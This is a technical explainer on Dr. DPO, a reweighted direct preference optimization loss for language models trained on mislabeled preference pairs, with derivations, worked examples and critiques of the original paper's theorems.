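# Dr. DPO: Training Language Models on Mislabeled Preference Pairs

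## Preference pairs, label noise and distributionally robust optimization

Dr. DPO (Distributionally Robustifying Direct Preference Optimization) is a method for training language models on human preference data in which some labels are wrong. It changes one line of the loss function of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common technique for training a model on people's choices between two responses. The new loss gives less weight to choices that look improbable under the current model, since many of these may be labeling errors. Wu, Xie and colleagues introduced the method in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* in July 2024 and presented the paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine authors come from the University of Science and Technology of China, Alibaba Group and Zhejiang University.

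Preference data are expensive to collect and usually noisy. DPO's loss function makes it especially sensitive to reversed preference labels.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Developers usually pre-train a chat model on large amounts of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate good example responses. Preference training comes next. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and a human rater, or sometimes another model, picks the better one. The prompt and its two responses, labeled chosen and rejected, form a preference pair.

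Learning from such choices requires an assumption about how they relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score, the reward r, and sets the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 at

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Raters who follow this model sometimes pick the response with the lower reward, so some disagreement is present even when nobody makes a clerical mistake.

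Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, first fits a separate reward model to the preference pairs. It then adjusts the language model to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model being trained and π₀ is the reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps π close to π₀, and the coefficient β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward text that the reward model scores inaccurately.

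Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x),

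where x is the prompt, y a response and Z(x) the rescaling constant. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, which makes it expensive even to estimate. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. The remaining term, β log(π/π₀), is the implicit reward of a response, and anyone who has the two models can compute it.

Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

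m = β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ).

The pair probability p = σ(m), the sigmoid of the margin, is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. The DPO loss is the average of −log p over all training pairs.

When training starts, the model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0, every p is 0.5 and every pair has a loss of 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and, some steps later, the model has made a chosen response 20 times as likely as under the reference model and the rejected response half as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × log 40, or about 0.37, so p is 0.59 and the loss is 0.53.

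### What a flipped pair does to training

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair moves the model. For a single pair it is

−β (1 − p) × ( ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) ).

A training step follows the negative of this gradient, raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Pairs whose label contradicts the model have a p near 0 and affect the update most, while those the model already orders correctly according to the label have a p near 1 and little effect. Rafailov and colleagues intended this, and annotated the factor in their formula as a higher weight for wrong reward estimates.

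This weighting is sensible as long as the label is right. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the true order of two responses. If the label is correct, p is 0.9 and the gradient factor is 0.1, but swapping the labels makes p 0.1 and the factor 0.9. The two terms in the bracket also trade places, so the flipped pair pushes the model in the wrong direction nine times as hard as the correct pair would push it in the right one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the weighting aggressive and risky for this reason in *ROPO*, a paper on a rival noise-resistant method. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly argues that wrongly labeled pairs probably sit where DPO makes its strongest updates. Dropping the factor doesn't solve the problem, because Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it.

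How far does the damage go if training runs to its optimum? Liang and colleagues worked this out for random flips, where every label has the same chance η of being wrong and η is below one half. If the true probability that raters prefer response 1 is P, the model that minimizes the DPO loss on the noisy data gives

P + (1 − 2P) × η.

If P = 0.9, the learned probability falls to 0.74 at a flip rate of 20% and to 0.58 at 40%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) expresses the same shift in terms of the margin, whose best value is the log-odds of the observed label. In this example, the margin shrinks from 2.20 on clean data to 1.05 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.32 at 40%.

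In this calculation, random label flips at a rate below 50% weaken the preference between the two responses but don't reverse it. This assumes that the model can average over many labels for comparable pairs, but a real training set often has only one label for a given pair. If that label is wrong, only similar pairs elsewhere in the data can correct it, and a large model may instead learn the wrong order for that pair.

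Liang and colleagues prove that it is difficult to identify mislabeled pairs by their high loss. In their example, the flip rate is 30% and there are two pairs, one labeled correctly and one flipped, on which 60% of raters would agree with the true order. The flipped pair is guaranteed to have the higher loss only if the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of the optimum for the noisy data, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Loss identifies flipped labels more reliably when raters largely agree. The difficulty matters for any method, including Dr. DPO, that uses the model's own probabilities to decide which labels to trust.

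### Pointwise and pairwise noise

Wu and colleagues divide noise in preference data into two kinds, which they illustrate with movie reviews. Pointwise noise is low-quality text, such as a review full of meaningless chatter. Pairwise noise is a wrong comparison, in which a rater or an error in the data places a worse review above a better one, even though both may be readable.

In the paper's experiments, pointwise noise is added to the supervised fine-tuning data, which makes the reference model π₀ worse but doesn't change the preference pairs. Pairwise noise leaves π₀ unchanged and swaps y⁺ and y⁻ in some of the training pairs. Each swap reverses the sign of the margin and turns p into 1 − p. The flip rate is the share of pairs that are swapped.

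Besides outright mistakes, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, attribute pairwise noise to disagreement between annotators and to pairs that are hard to tell apart. They model the noise in two ways. In the first, every label flips with the same probability. In the second, the chance of a correct label is σ(α × reward gap), so close pairs flip more often than clear ones. With α = 0.5, a pair whose rewards differ by 2 points is mislabeled 27% of the time, and a pair whose rewards differ by 0.2 points 48% of the time. Uniform flips are easier to simulate, and Wu and colleagues use them. The model that depends on the reward gap is probably closer to how people err, but its individual errors also do less harm, since confusing two nearly equal responses matters little.

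Both models treat a response as a single unit. Zhu and colleagues object that a rejected answer can contain correct reasoning steps and a preferred one can contain errors, and they consider Dr. DPO's use of one weight for the whole pair a limitation.

### Distributionally robust optimization

Some earlier remedies for pairwise noise need an explicit estimate of the flip rate. Wu and colleagues turned to distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to avoid this. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the observed data, which treats those data as exactly representative of the cases the model will meet. DRO instead minimizes the highest average loss across a set of possible distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock while knowing only the mean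 and variance of demand.

In modern DRO the set often consists of all distributions within some distance of the observed one. With the KL divergence as the distance, the problem is

minimize over models θ: the maximum, over all Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ η, of the average loss under Q.

P is now the observed distribution, in which each of the N training examples has probability 1/N, and η is now the radius of the set instead of a flip rate. The KL divergence KL(Q ‖ P) is the sum, over all examples z, of Q(z) × log( Q(z) / P(z) ). It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. KL(Q ‖ P) generally differs from KL(P ‖ Q).

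The inner maximum has a simple solution. One can replace the limit on the distance with a price τ per unit of KL divergence, called the temperature, and look for the probabilities q₁, …, q_N that maximize

average loss under Q − τ × KL(Q ‖ P).

Setting the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, shows that qᵢ is proportional to exp(lossᵢ / τ). *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) credits this formula to a 2013 paper by Hu and Hong, and notes that the worst-case distribution contains only the observed examples, with new weights.

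*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to the DPO loss under the name KLDPO. The table shows its effect on two pairs at τ = 1, using losses from a toy example by Wu and colleagues. Pair A has a loss of 0.1, and pair B, which has the flipped label, has a loss of 1.0. The weights are scaled so that ordinary training gives every pair a weight of 1.

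| | Pair A | Pair B (flipped) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, −log p | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Pair probability p | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| DPO gradient factor, 1 − p | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| exp(loss / τ) | 1.105 | 2.718 |
| DRO weight | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| DRO weight × gradient factor | 0.055 | 0.899 |

The weights are the exponentials divided by their mean, 1.912. Ordinary DRO thus gives more weight to pair B, which has the higher loss. Under plain DPO, pair B's gradient factor is already 6.6 times pair A's, and the DRO weights raise the ratio to about 16. The worst-case average loss is 0.74, compared with 0.55 for equal weights. Lowering the temperature widens the gap between the weights, and at τ = 0.1 nearly all the weight falls on pair B. At a very high temperature, the weights approach 1 and the method reduces to plain DPO.

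Such weights can help when a model's eventual users have different preferences from the people who labeled the data, which is the problem Xu and colleagues address. A high loss may then indicate a minority view that deserves more attention. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 models on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested them against preferences that shifted step by step toward anger. DPO's performance deteriorated as the gap widened, while KLDPO's held steady.

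The same weights do harm when the high-loss examples are errors. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, showed this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. They trained a small neural network with ordinary training and with two forms of DRO that use distance measures other than the KL divergence. On the original 5,049 training examples, both forms of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training and fluctuated heavily. The researchers then removed the 1,000 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, in five rounds of 200, and DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ordinary training became only slightly worse, but both forms of DRO became markedly worse and unstable again. As in the table, weights that rise with the loss concentrate training on the wrong labels, though this experiment used a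 small classifier and not a language model.

Robust statistics, a separate field from which DRO took part of its name, has traditionally dealt with protecting against bad data points. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many estimators from that field correspond to optimizing under the best distribution in the set, whereas DRO optimizes under the worst.

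## The claim that DPO already tolerates low-quality responses

Before introducing a new loss, Wu and colleagues argue that plain DPO is itself a form of DRO and that this makes it robust to pointwise noise. The argument begins with the reference model π₀, which should resemble the text used for its fine-tuning, low-quality responses included. DPO then looks for the model with the highest expected reward in the neighborhood of π₀:

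maximize over π: the average reward of responses from π, subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ η.

This has the same form as the inner maximization of a DRO problem, except that the radius η limits the distance from the reference model instead of from the training examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that DPO searches a family of distributions for a better model, so it doesn't rely solely on π₀.

### The closed-form reward

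Theorem 3.1 in the paper solves this problem. Write L = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) for the factor by which training changes the probability of a response, and E₀ for an average over responses from π₀. Two multipliers enforce the constraints: β for the radius and α for the rule that probabilities sum to one. The expression to maximize is

E₀[r × L] − β ( E₀[L log L − L + 1] − η ) + α ( E₀[L] − 1 ).

The average in the middle term equals the KL divergence, because E₀[L] = 1. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero for each response gives r − β log L + α = 0, so L = exp((r + α) / β). The rule that E₀[L] = 1 then fixes α at −β log E₀[exp(r/β)]. Solving for the reward yields

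r = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − α.

Since −α equals β log Z(x), this is the formula Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. The reward and the training loss stay the same.

In the original derivation, β is a penalty that the developer sets. The theorem reinterprets it as the multiplier for a radius, so each value of β corresponds to some distance that the model may move. The same steps work for other φ-divergences, which are distance measures of the form E₀[φ(L)] with φ convex. The reward is then βφ′(L) − α, where φ′ is the derivative of φ. Wu and colleagues credit this general formula to a 2024 paper by Wang and others, but derive it from the constrained problem.

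The derivation does not involve noise. It holds for any reference model, good or bad, and has no clean distribution against which to measure robustness.

### How β depends on the radius

Lemma 3.2 is the paper's link between β and noise. It gives the best β for a radius η as

β* = √( V / (2η) ),

where V is the variance of the reward under π₀. The formula comes from Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, a study of how to improve a decision system, such as one that selects advertisements, from the logs of its predecessor.

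To derive it, substitute the optimal L back into the problem. Only β remains, and its best value minimizes

βη + β log E₀[exp(r/β)].

When β is large, r/β is small, and a second-order expansion gives log E₀[exp(r/β)] ≈ E₀[r]/β + V/(2β²). The function to minimize becomes E₀[r] + βη + V/(2β). Its derivative, η − V/(2β²), is zero at the β in the lemma. With a variance of V = 1, a radius of η = 0.5 gives β = 1, and a radius of η = 50 gives β = 0.1.

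Faury and colleagues state the result as an approximation, whereas Wu and colleagues state it as an equality. The formula is exact if rewards follow a normal distribution, but it can fail badly at small β. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of −1, so that the variance is again 1. At β = 1, the optimal model has a KL divergence of 0.33 from the reference model, not far from the 0.5 given by the formula. At β = 0.1, it produces almost only responses with a reward of 1, and the divergence is 0.69 instead of 50. Even in the exact solution, however, a larger radius never requires a larger β.

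The lemma connects β with the radius. The paper separately assumes that a noisier reference model needs a larger radius, and justifies this only by saying that more noise requires a wider search. A simple case supports the assumption. Suppose a share q of the reference model's responses is junk and the rest follow the clean distribution. The clean model then lies at a KL divergence of log(1 / (1 − q)) from π₀, which is 0.22 for 20% junk, 0.69 for 50% and 2.3 for 90%. The radius needed to reach the clean model does grow with the share of junk, but it stays small until most responses are junk.

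Noise may also increase the reward variance, which would raise the best β. If clean responses have a reward variance of 1 and 20% of all responses score 3 points lower, the variance rises to 2.44. At a fixed radius, the best β under the lemma would then be 56% higher. Noise therefore lowers the best β only if the required radius grows faster than the variance.

### Experiments with low-quality text

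Wu and colleagues used the language model GPT-2-large and IMDB, a dataset of movie reviews, to test the argument. The reward was the score that the sentiment classifier SiEBERT gave each generated review. A fine-tuned GPT-2-large generated the high-quality training samples, and the same model without fine-tuning generated the low-quality ones. At a noise ratio of 20%, the model without fine-tuning generated 20% of the training data.

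The researchers plotted each model's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.1, both curves leveled off beyond a divergence of about 10, and the model trained on high-quality data did significantly better than the one trained on low-quality data. Pointwise noise can therefore harm DPO with a fixed β. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, also describe DPO as sensitive to noise in the data and prone to overfitting.

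Support for the theory comes from varying β. When all the training data were low quality, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1, and its advantage grew with the share of low-quality data. Wu and colleagues infer that the best β reflects the amount of noise in the reference model.

It is less clear whether the noise affected only the reference model, because the paper describes the IMDB setup in two ways. The main text of the July 2024 version reports adding low-quality preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, to the training set. It also describes the models in the β comparison as trained on data generated by GPT-2. An appendix to the April 2025 revision states that the data for the DPO stage stayed the same, so only the fine-tuned model differed between runs.

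If the appendix is right, the experiment isolates the effect of a bad reference model. If low-quality pairs also entered the DPO stage, less informative comparisons may have caused part of the damage. The ranking of the two β values would still hold, since both models had the same data, but we couldn't attribute that ranking to the reference model alone.

The appendix describes a cleaner experiment on Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues that each end in two assistant responses and a human preference label. The researchers fine-tuned the reference model on the rejected responses instead of the chosen ones and left the preference pairs unchanged. This noise is probably milder than the paper's example of meaningless chatter, because a rejected response may be readable and only somewhat worse than the chosen one.

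Wu and colleagues also varied the divergence. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the chosen response in Anthropic HH. The first column of results uses β = 0.1 for every divergence, and the second uses a β tuned for each one.

| Divergence | Win rate at β = 0.1 (%) | Win rate after tuning (%) | Tuned β |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 54.36 | 55.40 | 0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.36 | 54.75 | 0.05 |
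| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 45.02 | 54.59 | 0.0001 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 44.06 | 56.60 | 0.000001 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.7 | 41.17 | 58.45 | 0.000001 |

Tuning β reduces the gap between the best and worst divergence from 13.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that the radius matters more than the choice of divergence, disputing Wang and others, who had concluded that the choice affects how well a model learns the preferences. The table does show that the same β can permit very different amounts of movement under different divergences, so comparing them at a single β is unfair. But it provides little evidence about noise. The KL result at β = 0.1 equals the paper's score for DPO on unaltered data, which suggests that these runs contained no added noise, and the tuned β for KL is higher than the default.

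### Whether DPO guards against a worst case

The problem behind Theorem 3.1 is a single maximization of the reward over the model itself. It therefore has no adversary, unlike ordinary DRO, where the inner step works against the learner.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under π₀, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let β = 1. The solution gives the better response a probability of 73%. An adversary with the same KL penalty would give it 27%. Wu and colleagues define the worst-case distribution as the one that maximizes risk, but the distribution DPO finds is the most favorable one within the radius.

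This difference affects what can be proved. Faury and colleagues use a true worst case, in which the inner step puts more weight on high-cost examples. If the radius is suitable and there is enough data, the worst-case cost is at least as high as the true cost with a probability that the user chooses. A low worst-case cost is therefore good evidence that the true cost is also low. The highest reward within a radius of π₀ gives no such guarantee, because it is an upper bound on the reward that any model within that radius could get.

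Other work has the adversary that DPO lacks. *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) proves that contrastive learning, which teaches a model to tell matching examples from non-matching ones, amounts to DRO over the distribution of the non-matching examples. The worst case emphasizes the examples that are hardest to tell apart, which makes the model's task harder. For preference data, Ahmed, Wang and Wang, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, propose a version of DPO that optimizes the worst-case reward within a set of possibilities that depends on the data.

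Wu and colleagues answer the objection in an appendix. They note that the inner maximum in DRO is traditionally over a loss but varies between applications. They argue that the minimization happens in the reward-modeling stage of RLHF and the maximization in the reinforcement learning stage, and that DPO merges the two stages. They also see a shared motivation for DPO and DRO, since both start from a flawed distribution, which is the reference model in DPO and the training set in DRO.

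The reply does identify a minimum and a maximum, but they are of different quantities. One stage minimizes the error on the labels and the other maximizes the reward, and both help the learner. In DRO, the inner maximization raises the same loss that the outer minimization reduces.

KL-penalized training does have an adversarial interpretation, but it leads to the opposite advice about β. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to playing a game against an imagined opponent who alters the reward function. In DPO's notation, the opponent may subtract Δr from the reward of each response as long as E₀[exp(Δr/β)] ≤ 1. After any allowed change, the model's average reward is at least the original average minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

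With two equally likely responses, the opponent can lower the reward of one of them by almost 0.69 at β = 1, but by only a tenth of that at β = 0.1. A larger β thus protects against larger errors in the reward, and a small β isn't robust in general. Brekelmans and colleagues, whose β is the inverse of DPO's, reject an earlier suggestion that stronger regularization may hurt robustness. The IMDB result is compatible with this because it concerns a bad reference model, not errors in the reward.

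The IMDB result can be explained more simply, without DRO. The reward enters the optimal model through the factor exp(r/β), so lowering β gives the reward more influence relative to the reference model. Suppose a good response has a reward 0.3 points higher than a poor one. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the good response by exp(3), or about 20. If the reference model picks each response half the time, the trained model picks the good one 95% of the time. If the reference model picks the good response only 5% of the time, the trained model picks it just 51% of the time. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 403, and the trained model picks the good response 95% of the time even with the bad reference model.

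Under both explanations, a small β should do better when the reference model is bad, so comparing 0.01 with 0.1 can't distinguish them. To support the worst-case reading, an experiment would have to show that DPO limits the damage when the distribution shifts against the model. The IMDB test measures the reward of the trained model's own responses. It supports the narrower claim that letting the trained model move further from a bad reference model can recover some of the lost reward.

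Lowering β lets the model move further from the reference model, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the IMDB preference pairs, DPO still did worse with a lower β than it had with unflipped pairs.

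## The Dr. DPO loss and what makes it robust

Dr. DPO leaves β and the reference model alone and changes how training averages over the preference pairs. Plain DPO gives each of the N pairs the same weight. Wu and colleagues let the weights vary within a limit and choose the distribution Q over training pairs that solves

maximize over Q: the average of log p under Q, subject to KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ η′.

P is the observed distribution and η′ is the radius. The log-likelihood of a recorded label, log p, is the negative of the pair's DPO loss.

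### From the DPO loss to the Dr. DPO loss

As in ordinary DRO, a price per unit of KL divergence can replace the limit on the distance. Here the price is β′, and the expression to maximize is

average of log p under Q − β′ × KL(Q ‖ P).

The same calculation as before gives weights proportional to exp(log p / β′), which equals p^(1/β′). With these weights, the expression reaches its maximum of β′ log E[p^(1/β′)], where E is the ordinary average over the training pairs. Reversing the sign turns this into a loss:

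loss = −β′ log E[exp(log p / β′)].

Its gradient is the DPO gradient with each pair multiplied by the weight

w = p^(1/β′) / E[p^(1/β′)].

The weights average 1, so giving more weight to plausible pairs means giving less to implausible ones. As β′ grows, every weight approaches 1 and the loss approaches plain DPO. As β′ approaches 0, all the weight shifts to the best-fitted pair. Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default and describe 0.5 as conservative and 2 as risk-tolerant.

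In code, DPO averages the losses of the individual pairs with `losses.mean()`. Dr. DPO replaces that average with the following line, in which `beta_1` is β′:

```
-beta_1 * torch.log(torch.mean(torch.exp(-losses / beta_1)))
```

Wu and colleagues illustrate the weights with the two pairs from the DRO example above, a correct one with log p = −0.1 and a flipped one with log p = −1.0. They use β′ = 0.1, and the table also includes the default β′. The last column divides the flipped pair's gradient factor, w(1 − p), by the correct pair's.

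| | Weight of correct pair | Weight of flipped pair | Gradient factor, flipped ÷ correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.0008 |

At the default setting, the flipped pair still has 2.7 times as much influence as the correct one. The two have equal influence when β′ is about 0.48.

### Correct but difficult pairs

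The gradient contains two factors that work against each other. Wu and colleagues annotate 1 − p as a boost for mismatched pairs and w as a reduction for incorrect ones. Leaving out the average in the denominator of w, which is the same for all pairs, their product is

p^(1/β′) × (1 − p).

This product is largest at p = 1/(1 + β′). The most influential pairs therefore have a p of 0.5 at β′ = 1, 0.67 at β′ = 0.5 and 0.91 at β′ = 0.1. A small β′ concentrates training on pairs that the model already ranks the way their labels do.

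The formula depends only on p, so it downweights a difficult but correctly labeled pair as much as a flipped pair with the same p. At β′ = 0.1, a pair with p = 0.2 has about two millionths of the influence of a pair at the peak, so the model will hardly learn from it even if its label is right.

The discount is also absent at the start of training. Every p starts at 0.5, so every weight starts at 1 and the first update is the same as under plain DPO. Flipped pairs lose weight only after the model has learned the correct order from other pairs. Wu and colleagues write that the flip in their example pushes log p below −0.693, the value at p = 0.5, but this happens only once the model has learned the correct order.

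### Dependence on the batch

In practice, the average inside the logarithm covers a batch, not the whole dataset. A batch of one pair gives −β′ log(p^(1/β′)) = −log p, which is plain DPO for any β′. In larger batches, each pair's weight depends on the other pairs in the batch, and a batch that contains only flipped pairs is not down-weighted as a whole.

Batch size can affect how well Dr. DPO resists flipped labels. Suppose all pairs are comparable, raters agree on the true order and 20% of the labels are flipped. Plain DPO then settles at a probability of 0.80 for the true order. By the same calculation, Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 settles at 0.94 with batches of two and above 0.99 with batches of eight.

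The official *Dr. DPO* code applies the formula to the losses in a batch. Its example command uses batches of 64 pairs, two gradient accumulation steps (which process each batch in two parts) and four GPUs. The README doesn't specify whether the training program gathers the losses from all four GPUs before taking the logarithm. If it does, each average covers 32 pairs. If not, each covers 8. Eight pairs are enough in the simple case, but real batches mix easy and difficult prompts, so a low p is a less reliable sign of a flipped label.

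### A best case instead of a worst case

Dr. DPO minimizes the loss over both the model and the distribution Q, whereas ordinary DRO maximizes it over Q. Since training is supposed to raise the log-likelihood, the Q that maximizes it is the most favorable distribution within the radius, although Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as optimizing against worst-case pairwise scenarios.

In the paper's example with β′ = 0.1, the weights raise the sum of the two log-likelihoods from −1.1 to −0.2, which lowers the average loss per pair from 0.55 to 0.10. Wu and colleagues note the increase and say that the weights qualify as a worst-case distribution, but a worst-case distribution would raise the loss. Elsewhere they call Q the "ideal" distribution that ranks pairs correctly, which fits the formula better.

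The paper's appendix adds the KL penalty to the average log-likelihood, although a maximization should subtract it. Minimizing the printed expression would give weights proportional to p^(−1/β′), as in ordinary DRO. Maximizing with the penalty subtracted gives the weights that the paper reports.

KLDPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, does use the worst case. Its weights are proportional to p^(−1/τ), the inverse of Dr. DPO's p^(1/β′) when τ = β′. KLDPO therefore gives more weight to pairs with low p, while Dr. DPO gives more to pairs with high p. Xu and colleagues call Dr. DPO the work most closely related to theirs, but they don't mention this difference when discussing it.

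For the earlier pair whose true order has a probability of 0.9, a flipped label has 9 times the influence of a correct one under plain DPO and 81 times under KLDPO with τ = 1. Under Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, the two labels have equal influence.

The direction also matters when people honestly disagree. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one response and 20% prefer the other. With enough data, plain DPO learns a probability of 80% for the majority's choice. KLDPO with τ = 1 learns 67%, which gives the minority more influence than its share of raters. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 moves toward 100% and erases the minority preference. We can't tell which result is right from the labels alone, because a unanimous population with a 20% flip rate would produce the same data.

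Dr. DPO's loss belongs to a family known before the method appeared. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied the loss

(1/t) log E[exp(t × loss)],

where the number t is the tilt. Setting t = −1/β′ and using the DPO loss for each pair gives exactly the Dr. DPO loss. A positive tilt emphasizes the examples with the highest losses, which can help poorly served groups, and a negative tilt suppresses outliers. Li and colleagues used t = −2, equivalent to β′ = 0.5, in all their experiments with a negative tilt. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with 40% noise, their classifier reached an accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 82.0% for training on only the clean examples.

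Negative tilt can hide a poor fit. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* that the expected loss under negative tilt never exceeds the ordinary expected loss. If the average squared loss is at most κ², the gap between them is at most κ²/β′ in Dr. DPO's notation. So at a small β′, the Dr. DPO loss may be low while the DPO loss is much higher.

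### Why β′ = 1 resists random flips

Wu and colleagues support their default value with experiments. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, gives a theoretical reason for it. At β′ = 1, the loss on the full data is −log E[p], so minimizing it is the same as maximizing the average pair probability. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, a flip turns p into 1 − p. If every label flips independently with probability ε, the expected average is

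(1 − ε) E[p] + ε (1 − E[p]) = ε + (1 − 2ε) E[p].

For any ε below one half, the noisy average increases linearly with the clean average, so the same model maximizes both. Plain DPO lacks this property because −log p − log(1 − p) depends on p. Flips still weaken the signal. At a flip rate of 40%, an improvement of 0.10 in the clean average raises the noisy average by only 0.02, so the improvement is harder to detect in a small dataset.

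The result concerns the average over many possible flips. A model large enough to memorize its training set could still reach E[p] = 1 by learning every wrong label. It would learn them more slowly with Dr. DPO than with DPO, because the factor p(1 − p) is small when the model confidently rejects a flipped pair.

The derivation also assumes that all pairs have the same flip rate. If the rates differ, each pair's contribution shrinks by its own factor of 1 − 2ε. In the earlier noise model, where close pairs flip more often, this factor is 0.46 for a pair whose rewards differ by 2 points and 0.04 for one whose rewards differ by 0.2. Each pair's contribution still favors the correct order on average, but the optimum may change if the model must trade one pair off against another.

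Even if label noise doesn't change the optimum, the optimum may not accurately reflect what raters prefer. If 90% of them prefer a response, then on clean labels plain DPO would learn a probability of 0.90, but Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 moves toward 1. No finite margin is optimal for such a pair, so only conflicts with other pairs or the end of training limit how far the model moves from the reference model.

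Other values of β′ don't have the exact symmetry. With labels split 80 to 20, β′ = 2 gives a finite optimum, where the majority's choice has a probability of 0.94. At β′ = 0.5, the outcome depends on the probability the model already gives that choice. If it is below 0.20, training on these labels lowers it further. Training starts at 0.5, so the model would fall below 0.20 only if it first learned the wrong order from other pairs.

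### The upper bound in Theorem 4.2

Wu and colleagues also offer a formal guarantee. Their Theorem 4.2 states that, for any distribution Q within the radius, the loss under Q is probably no higher than the Dr. DPO loss on N samples plus an error term. If Q is the distribution of correctly labeled pairs, a low loss on noisy data would guarantee a good fit to the correct labels.

The proof doesn't establish this, because it defines the loss under Q as the average of log p, without the minus sign. It therefore bounds the log-likelihood from above, which bounds the loss from below. It also omits a term for the distance between the distributions. The correct inequality is

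average loss under Q ≥ Dr. DPO loss − β′ × KL(Q ‖ P),

and it can't rule out a high loss under Q. The two-pair example contradicts the theorem's central claim even without any reweighting. The observed distribution lies within every radius and has an average loss of 0.55, but the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is only 0.45.

The error term has a further problem. If log p lies between a and b, the term is

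2b × exp((b − a)/β′) / (N − 1 + exp((b − a)/β′)) × √((N/2) × log(1/δ)),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Since log p is never positive, neither is b, and the allowance for sampling error is zero or negative. The step that produces this factor needs the largest absolute value of log p, so |a| should replace b.

This repair corrects the sign but gives a very loose bound. For 170,000 pairs with log p between −5 and 0, β′ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the error term is about 4.4, while the loss on any pair is at most 5. At β′ = 0.1, the error term is about 5,000.

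### The influence of extreme mislabels

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies a stricter test of robustness based on the influence function, which measures how fast the trained parameters change when a small share of wrong labels enters clean data. A loss is redescending if this influence falls to zero as the mislabels become more extreme, that is, as the model prefers the response labeled rejected by an ever larger margin.

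Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that none of the existing DPO variants they examine, including Dr. DPO, is redescending. They find that Dr. DPO's influence stays bounded but approaches a nonzero constant, as DPO's does. They propose Hölder-DPO, whose influence has an extra factor p^γ for some γ > 0 and falls to zero.

But Dr. DPO's gradient contains p^(1/β′), which also falls to zero as p does. The conflict comes from the denominator of the weight. In the appendix on Dr. DPO, the gradient formula correctly divides by an average over all the training data, clean and flipped, but the influence formula that follows divides by an average over the flipped pairs alone. The weights of the flipped pairs then average 1 however implausible the pairs are, so on average they are not discounted. The same happens in a batch that contains only flipped pairs.

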